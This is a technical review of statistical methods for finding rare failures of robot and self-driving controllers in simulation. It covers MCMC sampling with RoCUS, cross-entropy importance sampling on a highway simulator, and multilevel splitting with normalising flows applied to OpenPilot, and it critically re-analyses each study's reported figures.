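All 15 means move in the requested direction. The size of each shift is harder to interpret because Zhou and colleagues give no standard deviations. Straight-line deviation falls by 67% for the dynamical system and by only 20% for the network. The smaller drop could be due to the network's usual behaviour rather than poor sampling. If the network seldom keeps the robot near the diagonal on any map, even its straightest rollouts will deviate noticeably from it.

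The sampled maps and paths are more informative than the means. When Zhou and colleagues looked for straight paths, the planner's samples had an open corridor along the diagonal with obstacles on either side, as expected from a planner that tries the direct route first. The dynamical system's samples had a similar corridor, but with slightly more obstacles than usual at its two ends. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the tail effect, through which obstacles at the ends hold the path close to the diagonal.

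The network's straightest paths mostly passed to the left of the diagonal. Zhou and colleagues restarted the sampler many times to check that this wasn't caused by a chain stuck on one side, and the bias appeared every time. The network's architecture treats left and right alike, so the likely cause is chance in the demonstrations or in the training, but they did not find out which. Retraining the network with every demonstration mirrored across the diagonal would have been a simple test.

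The network's samples also had obstacles right beside the path. Zhou and colleagues trace this to the smoothing of the demonstrations, which repeatedly moves each point to the midpoint between its two neighbours unless that would cause a collision. This pulls the path tight around the obstacles. In ordinary rollouts, the network's mean clearance is 0.262, compared with 0.312 for the unsmoothed planner, which supports this explanation. Passing so close to obstacles could cause collisions on a real robot with imprecise motors.

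Every map has 15 obstacle points, so the sampler cannot raise the dynamical system's clearance by removing any. The high-clearance maps instead have the obstacles crowded in the centre, and the robot swings wide around the whole cluster. In the lowest-clearance maps, the obstacles cluster near the start and the goal, where the robot has to squeeze past them. A crowded centre also gives the lowest legibility, which in this task is the cosine of the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the goal. The ordinary mean of 0.819 corresponds to a steady angle of 35 degrees, and the sampled mean of 0.650 to 49 degrees.

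### Reaching around a divider

The second task uses a simulated Franka Panda, an arm with seven joints, at the side of a table with a T-shaped divider. The arm starts above the table and has to reach a random point to the left or right of the divider, below its top. Zhou and colleagues tested a random-tree planner that works in joint angles, a network trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for closeness to the target, and a dynamical system. The dynamical system steers only the hand and leaves the joint angles to a separate program.

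RoCUS first sampled targets that the hand could reach with little movement. The mean distance the hand travelled fell from 3.74 to 1.19 under the planner and from 0.958 to 0.691 under the learned network. The planner's samples were mostly on the left, because the arm can reach some targets there by moving all its joints directly from their starting angles to their final ones, while every target on the right needs at least one intermediate posture. The network had learned efficient movements for both sides.

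Zhou and colleagues also looked for illegible movements, in which the hand first goes towards the wrong side. The planner often made them, but the network made none on 2,000 targets. Maximal mode cannot start in such a case, because when every rollout has the same value, the standard deviation is zero and the tester cannot standardise the measure.

The dynamical system reached fewer than 15% of its targets. Its formula guarantees that a point will reach the goal. Zhou and colleagues allowed for the hand's size by enlarging the divider in the controller's calculations, by 10 cm at the edges of its top, but the formula did not account for the rest of the arm. When they simulated the hand without the arm, the controller succeeded every time.

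Zhou and colleagues used RoCUS to sample targets with the smallest final distance, which were the successes. All of them were on the left. Their explanation is that the forearm or elbow catches on the edge of the divider even when the hand is clear of it, and that the arm's asymmetric joints make this more likely on the right. They doubled the margin at the edges from 10 to 20 cm, so that the hand took a wider route and kept the rest of the arm away too. They report that the success rate improved drastically, but give no figure. New samples covered both sides.

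This repair is the best evidence that looking at examples of a behaviour can help an engineer. It is weaker evidence for MCMC, because a plot of ordinary rollouts would have revealed the pattern within minutes. At a success rate of 10%, 100 random targets would give about ten successes, and if both sides were equally easy, all ten would be on the left only about once in a thousand times. Three numbers describe a target, so a tester can cover the space without MCMC. The left side also seems to have had problems of its own. Half of all targets are on the left, so even if every success was there, the arm failed on more than 70% of the targets on that side.

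### Did the chains cover the scenarios?

Each run of the chain took 10,000 steps and kept the last 5,000. In the arena, each step shifted every obstacle coordinate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, within a range 1.4 wide. For the arm, each step shifted the target and could jump the gap between the left and right regions.

As evidence that they drew enough samples, Zhou and colleagues plot the behaviour value at each step of three chains: straight-line deviation for the dynamical system and for the planner, and hand movement for the learned arm controller. The values soon settle into a range and move quickly up and down within it. They conclude that several thousand samples are usually sufficient.

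The plots rule out the most obvious problem, a chain that stays at one value or drifts throughout the run. They are less reliable for judging whether a chain covered the different kinds of scenario. A symmetrical controller deviates by the same amount on a map that forces the robot left and on the mirror image that forces it right, so a chain that saw only one of these kinds could still produce a normal-looking plot. The repeated restarts for the imitation network are better evidence of coverage, because a new chain can begin near a different group of scenarios. An estimate of how many independent samples each run was equivalent to would also have helped.

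### Does keeping the top k lose diversity?

Zhou and colleagues used the dynamical system's straightest paths to illustrate their objection to keeping the top k of N random rollouts. According to Zhou's thesis, they varied N from 50 to 10,000 with k fixed at 50, and varied k from 3,000 down to 10 with N fixed at 10,000. As they kept a smaller share of the rollouts, the paths crowded more closely around the diagonal. In the obstacle maps, the top 50 of 100 did not show the corridor clearly, while the top 50 of 10,000 showed a completely open corridor without the anchors at its ends.

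But these maps represent the top half and the top 0.5% of ordinary rollouts, so they differ greatly in how strong the behaviour is. A fairer comparison would keep the top fraction α of ordinary rollouts, using the same α as RoCUS. The two samples would then differ only because RoCUS's tolerance has a soft edge.

Zhou's example of a swerving car can serve as a test once it has numbers. Suppose that 1% of scenarios contain a farm animal and make the car swerve by 4 units, 4% contain a pedestrian (2 units), 10% contain a dangling branch (about 1 unit), and the rest cause no swerve. The tester would see the following mixtures on average:

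| Method | Farm animal | Pedestrian | Branch | No swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 of 100 | 2% | 8% | 20% | 70% |
| Top 50 of 10,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top 1,000 of 10,000 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| RoCUS, maximal mode, α = 0.1 | 14% | 53% | 32% | under 0.1% |

The second row shows the loss of diversity that Zhou and colleagues describe. The loss disappears in the third row, where the tester keeps a tenth of the rollouts. RoCUS puts somewhat more weight on the stronger swerves, but an engineer would learn much the same from either sample.

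### What people learned, and later work

RoCUS is meant to help people understand controllers, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it on people. The findings about the network and the arm are the researchers' own interpretations of their plots. A direct test would show one group of engineers the RoCUS samples and another group an equal number of top-tenth rollouts, then ask both to predict what the robot will do in new scenarios. Zhou's thesis reports no such study. It leaves to future work a user interface and a version of RoCUS that compares two controllers, for instance to find roads on which a new driving program swerves more than the old one.

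Later work has focused on sampling and automatic repair. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, object that RoCUS samples inefficiently and offers no way to fix the failures it finds. They give each rollout a cost J and sample scenarios in proportion to P0 · exp(J). They then sample designs in proportion to an assumed distribution of reasonable designs times exp(−J̄), where J̄ is the average cost over the failures found so far. They alternate between the two steps because a repaired design fails in new ways.

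Dawson and Fan compare a random-walk sampler like that of RoCUS with one that also uses the gradient of the density. The second sampler proposes each new point by taking a small step uphill and adding random noise, then accepts or rejects it by the usual rule. This requires a simulator that can compute how the cost changes with every input. Zhou and colleagues had ruled out gradient-based attacks because simulators usually can't do this, but Dawson and Fan argue that many now can.

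Dawson and Fan tried both chains on problems that included robot search teams, drone formations and power grids, and checked the predicted failures against 100,000 random rollouts. Both chains predicted the worst cases accurately. For drone formations and power grids, two methods without MCMC, one of them a local search by gradient descent, wrongly indicated that the final design had no failures left. This supports the kind of sampling that RoCUS uses, although they did not test RoCUS's own weight g. The chain with gradients converged in less than half as many iterations, but computing the gradients typically made the runtime two to three times longer, so it saves little or no time except on problems with many dimensions, where its advantage was greater. *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) extended the gradient-based approach to end-to-end tests of systems that include robots acting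 on camera images.

Even with gradients, crossing between separate groups of failures remains difficult. Dawson and Fan therefore run several chains from different starting points, and can raise the weight on the cost gradually so that the chains spread out before the failures dominate. They also prove that the number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions, but the proof assumes a smooth cost, which rigid contact between objects violates. The full bound contains the factor exp(40LR²), where L limits how quickly the slope of the cost can change and R is the radius of the region in which the base distribution may be irregular. Even with L = 1 and R = 1, that factor is about 2 × 10^17.

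## Cross-entropy importance sampling: crashes on a simulated highway

RoCUS returns examples of a behaviour but does not estimate the probability of failure. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) set out to estimate that probability for a self-driving car in ordinary human traffic. They simulated six cars on about 2 km of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. One was the car being tested, and a learned model of human driving steered the other five.

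The tested car had one of two learned controllers. The *non-vision policy* senses its surroundings mainly by lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. The *vision policy* also receives a camera image, which the simulator has to render, so its rollouts take about 15 times as long. O'Kelly and colleagues used importance sampling for both policies, with the *cross-entropy method* to find the proposal distribution.

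### A base distribution learned from traffic

Each scenario has two parts. The first is the starting layout, which has four numbers for each car: its position within a 40-metre stretch of road, its distance from the centre of its lane (up to 0.25 m), its angle from straight ahead (up to 3.6 degrees) and its speed (10 to 20 m/s). O'Kelly and colleagues chose these ranges themselves and made values near the middle of each range the most likely.

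The second part describes how the five other drivers behave and comes from data. In *generative adversarial imitation learning*, one neural network drives a simulated car, and a second is trained to distinguish its driving from recorded human driving. The first network trains until the second can hardly tell the difference. O'Kelly and colleagues trained several driver networks this way and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the 404 weights in their last layers. Each rollout uses one set of weights drawn from this distribution. Together with the 24 numbers for the starting layout, that makes 428 dimensions, which O'Kelly and colleagues round to 500.

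The spread of this distribution shows how much the weights vary between training runs, not how much human drivers vary. All five cars also share one set of weights, so a reckless draw makes all of them reckless at once. According to Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, the public dataset for this road covers only 45 minutes of traffic, with ten positions per second. It is therefore very unlikely to contain many manoeuvres that happen once in 100,000 trips.

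Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that driver models trained to control one car among recorded ones got rapidly worse when they controlled many cars together. A small error by one car unsettles its neighbours, causing them to make errors too. If that happened in a safety test, the simulated traffic would be more dangerous than real traffic and the estimate of p would be too high. In the published reviews of the highway study, one reviewer asked how accurately the model predicted real drivers on data held back from training. More recently, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes counterfactual validity as the most fundamental concern about such models. This is, broadly, whether simulated drivers would react as people do in situations that nobody recorded.

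### Time to collision

The behaviour measure is the smallest *time to collision* during the rollout. Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the car ahead is 20 m away and 5 m/s slower, the time to collision is 4 s. A rollout counts as dangerous if the smallest value is at or below a threshold γ. O'Kelly and colleagues used thresholds from 0.14 to 0.20 s for the non-vision policy and from 0.22 to 0.25 s for the vision policy. These are much stricter than the threshold in Warner and colleagues' truck tests, where anything under 1.5 s counted as a near miss.

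This measure distinguishes a near miss from an uneventful drive, which would look the same in a record of crashes and non-crashes, so a search can make progress before it has found any failure. It also doesn't require deciding who was to blame.

### How the cross-entropy method works

Nobody can write down the ideal proposal for a driving simulator, but a tester can choose a simpler family of distributions, such as normal ones, and look for the member closest to it. Reuven Rubinstein introduced a method for this around 1999, and Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, describe it in detail. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

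D = Σ q*(x) · ln[q*(x) / q(x)],

where q* is the ideal proposal and q a candidate. Only the ln q(x) part depends on the candidate, and q* is proportional to P0(x) · fail(x). The best candidate is therefore the one that maximises

Σ P0(x) · fail(x) · ln q(x).

The tester can estimate this sum from rollouts drawn from whatever proposal is currently in use, with the usual weights w(x) = P0(x)/(current proposal). The result is a maximum-likelihood fit to the failures, in which each failure counts w times. For a normal distribution, the new mean is simply the weighted average of the failures:

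new mean = Σ w(x) fail(x) x / Σ w(x) fail(x).

Minimising the variance of the estimate directly would be more to the point, but it seldom has such an easy solution.

If no rollout fails, there is nothing to fit. The method therefore begins with an easier threshold and tightens it in rounds:

1. Draw N scenarios from the current proposal, starting with P0, and run them.
2. Set a temporary threshold so that the most dangerous fraction ρ of the rollouts is beyond it. If this is stricter than the real threshold, use the real one.
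3. Weight the rollouts beyond the threshold by w.
4. Refit the proposal to them, and repeat.

The tester then draws a new batch from the final proposal and uses it to compute the importance-sampling estimate. Corso and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.2 as the usual range for ρ.

Suppose failure occurs when a standard normal variable exceeds 4, with ρ = 0.1 and very many draws per round. In the first round, the top tenth of draws lies above 1.28 and averages 1.75, so the next proposal is N(1.75, 1). A tenth of the draws from that proposal exceed 3.04, and their weighted average, 3.32, becomes the next mean. In the third round, the top tenth starts at 4.60, which is above the failure level, so the method uses 4 as the threshold and arrives at N(4.23, 1). With 10,000 draws, this final proposal gives a relative error of about 2%, as good as a proposal centred on 4 by hand.

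Kroese and colleagues give a larger example, a project with ten tasks whose durations are random and average one unit each. They estimate the probability that the longest chain of dependent tasks takes at least 20 units. Five rounds of 100,000 draws raised the threshold from 7.05 to 20. The resulting proposal raised the average duration of the tasks that several long chains share to about four units each, and left a task that lies only on a short chain almost unchanged. A million further draws gave an estimate of 1.72 × 10^-6 with a relative error of 2%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 1.5 billion draws for the same accuracy, roughly a thousand times the 1.5 million used here, including the five learning rounds.

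### Restricting the search

The highway problem has 428 dimensions instead of ten, and O'Kelly and colleagues allowed the proposal to change only a little. For the starting layout, the search could change the shape of each distribution within limits but not its range. For the drivers, it could shift the average of each network weight by at most 0.01 and could not change the covariance matrix, which describes how the weights vary together. They set these limits mainly for numerical reasons, but also to keep the driving realistic, since a proposal free to choose any weights could make the other cars drive as if they were trying to cause a crash.

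Importance weights vary wildly when a proposal differs from P0 in many dimensions at once. Suppose the 404 network weights were independent and normal, and the proposal shifted each by a tenth of its standard deviation. Each shift would be too small to notice on its own, but the average squared importance weight would be exp(404 × 0.1²), or about 57, so 57 draws would carry about as much information as one unweighted draw. With shifts of 0.3 standard deviations, the average squared weight would be about 6 × 10^15.

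O'Kelly and colleagues had far too few rollouts to refit the covariance matrix, which has 81,810 separate entries. For the non-vision policy, they ran 5,000 rollouts in each round, and their final setting of ρ = 0.01 left 50 for fitting. For the vision policy, only ten were left. Beh, Morio and Simatos (2025), in *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling*, report that the cross-entropy method typically works well up to about ten dimensions and then quickly deteriorates, mainly because the covariance estimate becomes inaccurate. They prove that the number of draws needed for an accurate covariance matrix grows faster than the number of dimensions. In unfavourable cases, it grows roughly as the square of the number of dimensions if the proposal halves the variance in some direction. Their proof assumes that the event is not very rare, so it is only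 a guide here.

One compromise is to let the covariance change in only a few directions. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer tried this in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) on five problems with 40 to 202 dimensions, including a fighter jet pulling out of a dive despite drifting sensors. On each problem, one of their two restricted versions had a smaller error than proposals with full covariance matrices. Proposals with several components also suit failures that fall into separate groups. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes estimation as less stable in such cases. O'Kelly and colleagues left methods that scale better with dimension to later work, such as *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020).

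### The estimates

The table gives the estimated probability of a dangerous event per rollout, in units of 10^-5, with standard errors. The scored batches had 100,000 rollouts for the non-vision policy and about 50,000 for the vision policy.

| Policy and threshold | Plain Monte Carlo, 1.3 million | Plain Monte Carlo, same size as scored batch | Cross-entropy, scored batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-vision, 0.14 s | 1.24 ± 0.31 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 1.98 ± 0.89 |
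| Non-vision, 0.15 s | 8.06 ± 0.79 | 10.0 ± 3.2 | 6.6 ± 1.5 |
| Non-vision, 0.19 s | 133 ± 3 | 132 ± 12 | 108 ± 10 |
| Non-vision, 0.20 s | 186 ± 4 | 185 ± 14 | 164 ± 14 |
| Vision, 0.22 s | – | 11.3 ± 4.6 | 5.9 ± 1.8 |
| Vision, 0.23 s | – | 20.6 ± 6.2 | 13.0 ± 2.9 |
| Vision, 0.24 s | – | 43.2 ± 9.0 | 19.0 ± 3.1 |
| Vision, 0.25 s | – | 67.5 ± 11.3 | 45.2 ± 13.5 |

The learned proposals produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous events as plain Monte Carlo for the non-vision policy, and up to 18 times as many for the vision policy. O'Kelly and colleagues report that the variance of the non-vision estimate fell by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the threshold, but the standard errors in the table correspond to smaller reductions. Squaring their ratios shows that the variance fell by factors of 2.5, 4.4 and 1.5 at the first three thresholds and rose slightly at the mildest, 0.20 s. For the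 vision policy, it fell by factors of 6.4, 4.5 and 8.2, and again rose at 0.20 s. A proposal trained for very dangerous events can make somewhat milder ones too rare, and the few that are sampled then have large weights, which increases the variance.

In seven of the eight rows, the cross-entropy estimate is lower than that of the largest plain run. No single gap is much more than 2.5 standard errors, and the rows share rollouts, so this could be chance. But importance samplers tend to underestimate when the proposal visits some of the failures too rarely, and their error bars are then too small as well. Kroese and colleagues give a severe example with 80 biased coins, each landing heads a tenth of the time. The chance of at least 48 heads is 8.1 × 10^-28. The cross-entropy method gave 3 × 10^-28 with an estimated relative error of 30%, so its estimate was more than five standard errors below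 the true value. A variant that first drew failures by MCMC and fitted the proposal to those gave 7.96 × 10^-28, with a fifth as many learning draws.

O'Kelly and colleagues call their estimates for the vision policy better calibrated than the plain ones. The table shows smaller error bars for their estimates at three of the thresholds, but without a large reference run for that policy, it doesn't show which estimates are closer to the truth.

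### Counting the rollouts spent on learning

The comparison above leaves out the rollouts used to find the proposal. For the non-vision policy, that search took 100 rounds of 5,000 rollouts, or 500,000 in total, before the 100,000 scored rollouts. Kroese and colleagues say that learning a proposal usually needs far fewer draws than scoring, and mention 1,000 per round for learning and 100,000 for scoring.

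Would plain Monte Carlo have done as well with all 600,000? Its standard error is about sqrt(p/N). At the strictest threshold, the best available value of p is the 1.24 × 10^-5 from the large run, so the standard error would be

sqrt(1.24 × 10^-5 / 600,000) = 0.45 × 10^-5.

That is half the cross-entropy method's 0.89 × 10^-5. Plain Monte Carlo would have had about seven dangerous events to count and would have done better, even if p is as high as the cross-entropy estimate. It would also have done better at the three milder thresholds.

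The proposal only has to be learned once, so it could save simulations overall if the tester kept drawing from it. At the strictest threshold, each scored draw is worth about 1.6 plain ones. The savings would offset the simulations used for learning after roughly 870,000 scored draws, although the uncertainty in p alone puts this figure anywhere from half a million to nearly three million. O'Kelly and colleagues also ran the learning with several values of ρ to find a good one, which took additional simulations.

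The vision-policy experiment used 20 rounds of 1,000 rollouts, then 50,000 scored draws, for a total of 70,000. The true p at 0.22 s is uncertain. With 70,000 rollouts, plain Monte Carlo would have a standard error of 2.9 × 10^-5 if p is 5.9 × 10^-5, as the cross-entropy run suggests, or 4.0 × 10^-5 if p is 11.3 × 10^-5. The cross-entropy method reached 1.8 × 10^-5, which plain Monte Carlo would need between 180,000 and 340,000 rollouts to match. If that standard error is accurate, the cross-entropy method reduced the number of rollouts needed by a factor of about 2.5 to 5. At 0.25 s, plain Monte Carlo would still have been more efficient.

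The vision policy gained more because O'Kelly and colleagues had already chosen the method's settings on the faster simulator and ran much less simulation to learn the proposal. They say that even 100 rollouts per round gave similar behaviour. With ρ = 0.01, that would mean refitting the proposal to a single rollout each round, which suggests that a roughly correct shift in the proposal achieves most of the gain.

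These modest savings fit a theoretical result from Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026). In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, they show that an importance-sampling estimate becomes reliable once the number of draws is large compared with w(x)/p for typical failures x. For plain Monte Carlo, where w is 1, this means that the expected number of failures must be large. With normal distributions and failures on one side of a flat boundary, the best proposal needs far fewer draws than plain Monte Carlo to become reliable. But their calculations suggest that plain Monte Carlo may converge faster once both methods have enough draws, which the non-vision simulator was fast enough to supply.

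How to count the learning runs also depends on what the tester wants. Warner and colleagues report a computing cost of $0.52 per truck collision for their generative model, based on the 300 evaluation runs alone. Adding the 13 hours of training raises this to about $2.20. But the training runs also produced about 24 collisions, and a tester who only wants examples can use those too, which lowers the cost to about $0.60. O'Kelly and colleagues computed their probabilities from the final batch only. They could have made use of some of the learning runs by combining the final batch with the earlier rounds, since each round is itself an importance sample.

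### What the proposal learned, and what the measure rewarded

The final proposal also shows which traffic situations are dangerous for the tested car. It placed the other cars so that they boxed the tested car in, and made the cars behind it 20% faster. The starting conditions varied half as much as under P0, which means the search had settled on particular layouts. The shifted network weights made the other drivers change lanes and brake hard more often. An engineer can use this information even if P0 is wrong and the probabilities are therefore inaccurate.

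Many of the dangerous events were sideswipes, largely because O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the tested car. They stopped the simulation when the bodywork touched something, so the time to collision never reached zero. In a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, the front bumper is 2.25 m from the centre and the doors are 0.9 m from it. If another car closes in at 5 m/s, the time to collision at the moment of contact is 0.45 s at the bumper and 0.18 s at the door. With a threshold of 0.20 s, only the collision at the door counts as dangerous.

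The figures near 10^-5 are not crash probabilities, because a collision at the bumper counts at the strictest threshold, 0.14 s, only if the closing speed is at least 16 m/s. The cars start at 10 to 20 m/s, so one of them would usually have to brake almost to a standstill first.

Measuring the gap between the nearest points of the two bodies would remove the preference for sideswipes. Every crash would score zero, so the measure could no longer rank crashes by severity, but it would still guide the search towards them. Warner and colleagues add a second measure, the deceleration needed to avoid a collision. The truck cannot brake hard enough if this exceeds 7 m/s². Avoiding four of the nine collisions that their generative model found would have required braking harder than this limit. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the truck's planning software.

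## Multilevel splitting: near-crashes of the OpenPilot driver assistant

The cross-entropy method works only if the tester picks a suitable family of proposals, and its weights become erratic in hundreds of dimensions. *Multilevel splitting*, which engineers also call subset simulation, needs neither proposals nor weights. The tester keeps the most dangerous rollouts, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats this with a stricter danger threshold each time. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) traces the idea to 1950s work on particle transmission and the shapes of polymer molecules. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) used it to test OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system already in use on public roads.

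### A small probability as a product of larger ones

Let L1, L2, …, LK be thresholds of increasing severity, the last of which is the real one. A rollout that crosses LK has crossed all the others too, so

p = P(cross L1) · P(cross L2, given L1) · … · P(cross LK, given LK−1).

None of these factors has to be small. If half of the remaining rollouts cross each threshold, 13 thresholds bring the probability down to 1/8,192. A 14th, which 82% of the remaining rollouts cross, brings it to 10^-4.

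To illustrate the procedure, suppose a tester wants to estimate the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 3.72, which is about 10^-4. The tester draws 1,000 values from the base distribution, takes their median of about 0 as the first threshold, and replaces the 500 values below it with copies of randomly chosen survivors. Identical copies would add no information, so the tester moves each copy with some MCMC steps that target the base distribution restricted to values above the threshold. The median of the new set, about 0.67, becomes the second threshold, and the third is about 1.15. After 13 rounds, the threshold has reached about 3.67, and about 82% of the values exceed 3.72. The estimated probability is that share multiplied by (1/2)^13, or about 10^-4.

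Ordinary MCMC needs a failing scenario to start from and gives no failure probability. Splitting solves both problems, since the chains start from survivors and the shares multiply to p. Dean and Dupuis (2007), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, point to a further advantage over importance sampling, whose weights have no upper limit. Some versions of splitting also attach weights to the copies, but these can never exceed one. In the version they study, the number of copies varies, and a badly chosen measure can make it grow exponentially. Keeping the total fixed, as in the example, prevents this.

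### Why the variance grows so slowly

Estimating a factor s from N independent rollouts gives a relative variance of (1 − s)/(sN), the same formula as for plain Monte Carlo. With s = 1/2, this is 1/N. Multiplying independent estimates with small errors roughly adds their relative variances, so the 14 levels give about 13.2/N. Plain Monte Carlo with N rollouts has a relative variance of about 10,000/N. If p falls from 10^-4 to 10^-8, splitting needs 27 levels instead of 14 and its relative variance doubles, while that of plain Monte Carlo becomes 10,000 times larger. In general, the number of levels is about ln(1/p)/ln(1/s), so the relative variance of splitting grows with log(1/p) rather than 1/p.

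Practice varies on how many rollouts to keep. *SCARCE* (2026) gives a tenth as the typical share, and Cérou and Guyader suggest three quarters. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, studied the version that replaces only a few rollouts at a time. They proved that its relative variance approaches ln(1/p)/N as N grows, and that replacing a single rollout each time is best. For p = 10^-4 under ideal conditions, the choices compare as follows:

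| Share kept each round | Relative variance | Total rollouts | Rollouts for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 36/N | 3.7N | 13,300 |
| One half | 13.2/N | 7.5N | 9,900 |
| All but one rollout | 9.2/N | 10.2N | 9,400 |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 10,000/N | N | 1,000,000 |

The total computation hardly depends on the share of rollouts replaced in each round. But replacing one rollout at a time takes about 8,500 sequential rounds, so a tester with many processors will prefer to replace more per round.

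"Ideal" means that the tester can draw new rollouts independently and exactly from P0 restricted to rollouts beyond the current threshold. Bréhier and colleagues call this assumption a severe limitation in practice. They also assume that the measure varies continuously, so that no two rollouts tie. With MCMC, the copies resemble their originals, which introduces bias and correlations that disappear only as the number of steps grows. Each step requires another rollout. At ten steps per copy, the 9,900 rollouts in the table become about 87,000, which is still 11 times fewer than plain Monte Carlo requires.

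Choosing the thresholds from the rollouts does much less harm. Cérou and Guyader proved that, for large N, the result is as precise as with optimally placed fixed thresholds.

### OpenPilot in a simulator

OpenPilot, made by Comma AI, steers a car and controls its speed on highways while a human driver supervises. At the time of the test, drivers had used it for more than 10 million miles in over 4,500 vehicles. Neural networks use images from a dashboard camera to locate lanes and other vehicles, and a planner then chooses a path.

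Norden and colleagues connected OpenPilot to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that renders camera images. OpenPilot's components normally exchange messages whenever they are ready, so the same scenario could turn out differently on a second run. To make runs repeatable, Norden and colleagues forced the control components to run in a fixed order. Without repeatability, MCMC would have to sample the randomness too, as RoCUS does for random planners.

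Each rollout simulates six vehicles, one of them driven by OpenPilot, for up to 10 seconds on about a kilometre of highway with a bend. A scenario consists of 426 numbers: four for the weather, three for each vehicle's starting position and speed, and the 404 network weights that control the other drivers, as in O'Kelly's earlier highway study. The behaviour measure is again the smallest time to collision, but here it is measured between the vehicles' outlines so that every collision counts.

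Norden and colleagues ran splitting seven times with 450 initial samples each, and gave plain Monte Carlo the same number of rollouts. About 160,000 further plain rollouts served as the reference. Splitting had lower variance than plain Monte Carlo for events with a probability below about 10^-3, which corresponds to a time to collision below 0.8 seconds. At 0.1 seconds or less, it cut the variance by up to a factor of ten. For more common events, plain Monte Carlo was better.

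How does this compare with the theory? Under ideal conditions, Bréhier and colleagues' cost formula gives splitting an advantage whenever

(ln p)² − ln p < (1 − p)/p,

which holds for any p below about 0.17. The predicted gain is 18-fold at 10^-3 and about 106-fold at 10^-4. OpenPilot's tests show no gain at 10^-3 and at most a tenfold one near 10^-4, so they fall short by a factor of roughly 10 to 20 in both places. Ten or so MCMC steps per copy would explain most of that, but Norden and colleagues do not report how many they used.

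### One near-crash in 1,250 miles

Norden and colleagues counted a rollout as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, which includes crashes and extremely near misses. This happened in about 1 of every 10,000 rollouts. At an average speed of about 20 m/s, a 10-second rollout covers 200 metres, so 10,000 rollouts cover 2,000 km, or about 1,250 miles.

The reference run would have contained only about 16 such failures. With 16 events, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from roughly 1 in 770 to 1 in 2,200 miles, not counting any error from the simulator itself.

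Norden and colleagues compare the result, with strong caveats, to how often human drivers take over from automated systems, which is called a disengagement. Comma AI claimed about one disengagement per hour in 2018, and Waymo claimed one per 11,000 miles. Companies do not publish what they count as a disengagement, so these numbers are of little use for checking the simulation. The simulated car came close to crashing once per 1,250 miles, or about every 28 hours at 20 m/s, which is far less often than Comma AI's drivers took over.

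### A sampler fitted to the failures

Splitting ends with a set of failures but no quick way to draw more. Norden and colleagues therefore trained a normalising flow on the failures it had found. A flow takes a draw z from a simple distribution, usually a normal one, and passes it through a series of invertible functions with trainable weights. If g is the whole series and y = g(z), the density of the result is

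q(y) = n(z) / |det J(z)|,

where n is the normal density and the determinant of J, the matrix of g's derivatives, measures how much g stretches space around z. Training adjusts the weights to make the known failures as probable as possible under q. Since the density of every draw is known, the tester can use q as a proposal for importance sampling.

The flow produced about a thousand times as many failures as plain Monte Carlo at 0.1 seconds or less, and cut the variance about a hundredfold for events below 1 second. The budget for plain Monte Carlo included the rollouts spent on splitting, so this comparison is fairer than the one in the cross-entropy study. The headline claim that the method needs 100 times fewer simulations depends on the flow, because splitting alone reduced the number by at most a factor of 10.

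Norden and colleagues report the variance of the flow's estimates but not how close they came to the reference. If splitting misses a group of failures, the flow never trains on them. As with the cross-entropy method, the estimate can then be too low despite small error bars.

Splitting can miss groups of failures because repeated copying leaves a sample descended from fewer and fewer of the original rollouts. If a tester replaces half of 450 rollouts in each of 13 rounds, the final 450 descend from at most about 40 of the originals. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, warn that the chains can become trapped in one region when failures lie in several. They propose choosing the intermediate thresholds so that survivors remain in several directions.

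### Rain, sun and an overconfident planner

Norden and colleagues reduced OpenPilot's failing scenarios to two dimensions and saw four clusters, one for each combination of weather (sun or rain) and relative speed between the vehicles (low or high). Crashes were glancing at low relative speed and violent at high relative speed. Under the base distribution, the median failure in rain was twice as likely as the median failure in direct sunlight.

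In one of the sunlight failures, OpenPilot at first detects the car ahead and estimates its position with fairly low uncertainty. Then the sun blinds the camera. The perception networks correctly report high uncertainty about where the car is, but their best estimate of its position also shifts forward. The planner relies on this estimate and gives too little weight to the uncertainty. It plans a path that would be safe if the other car were that far ahead, and OpenPilot accelerates into the car.

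Norden and colleagues say that nobody could find this failure by investigating either component in isolation. That seems a little strong, since a tester could feed the planner a shifted and very uncertain position and watch what it does. But the tester would have to think of that combination first, whereas the search on the whole system found it without anyone specifying it in advance. Whatever the exact failure rate, the finding also suggests that the planner should leave more room when perception is uncertain.

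### From the simulator to real roads

Most cars with OpenPilot also had radar, which CARLA could not simulate at the time. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that radar might have prevented some of the crashes. This is especially relevant to the sun-glare failure, because sunlight does not blind radar. The simulation also left out the system that disengages OpenPilot when the driver looks away from the road, and it had no human driver to take over in an emergency.

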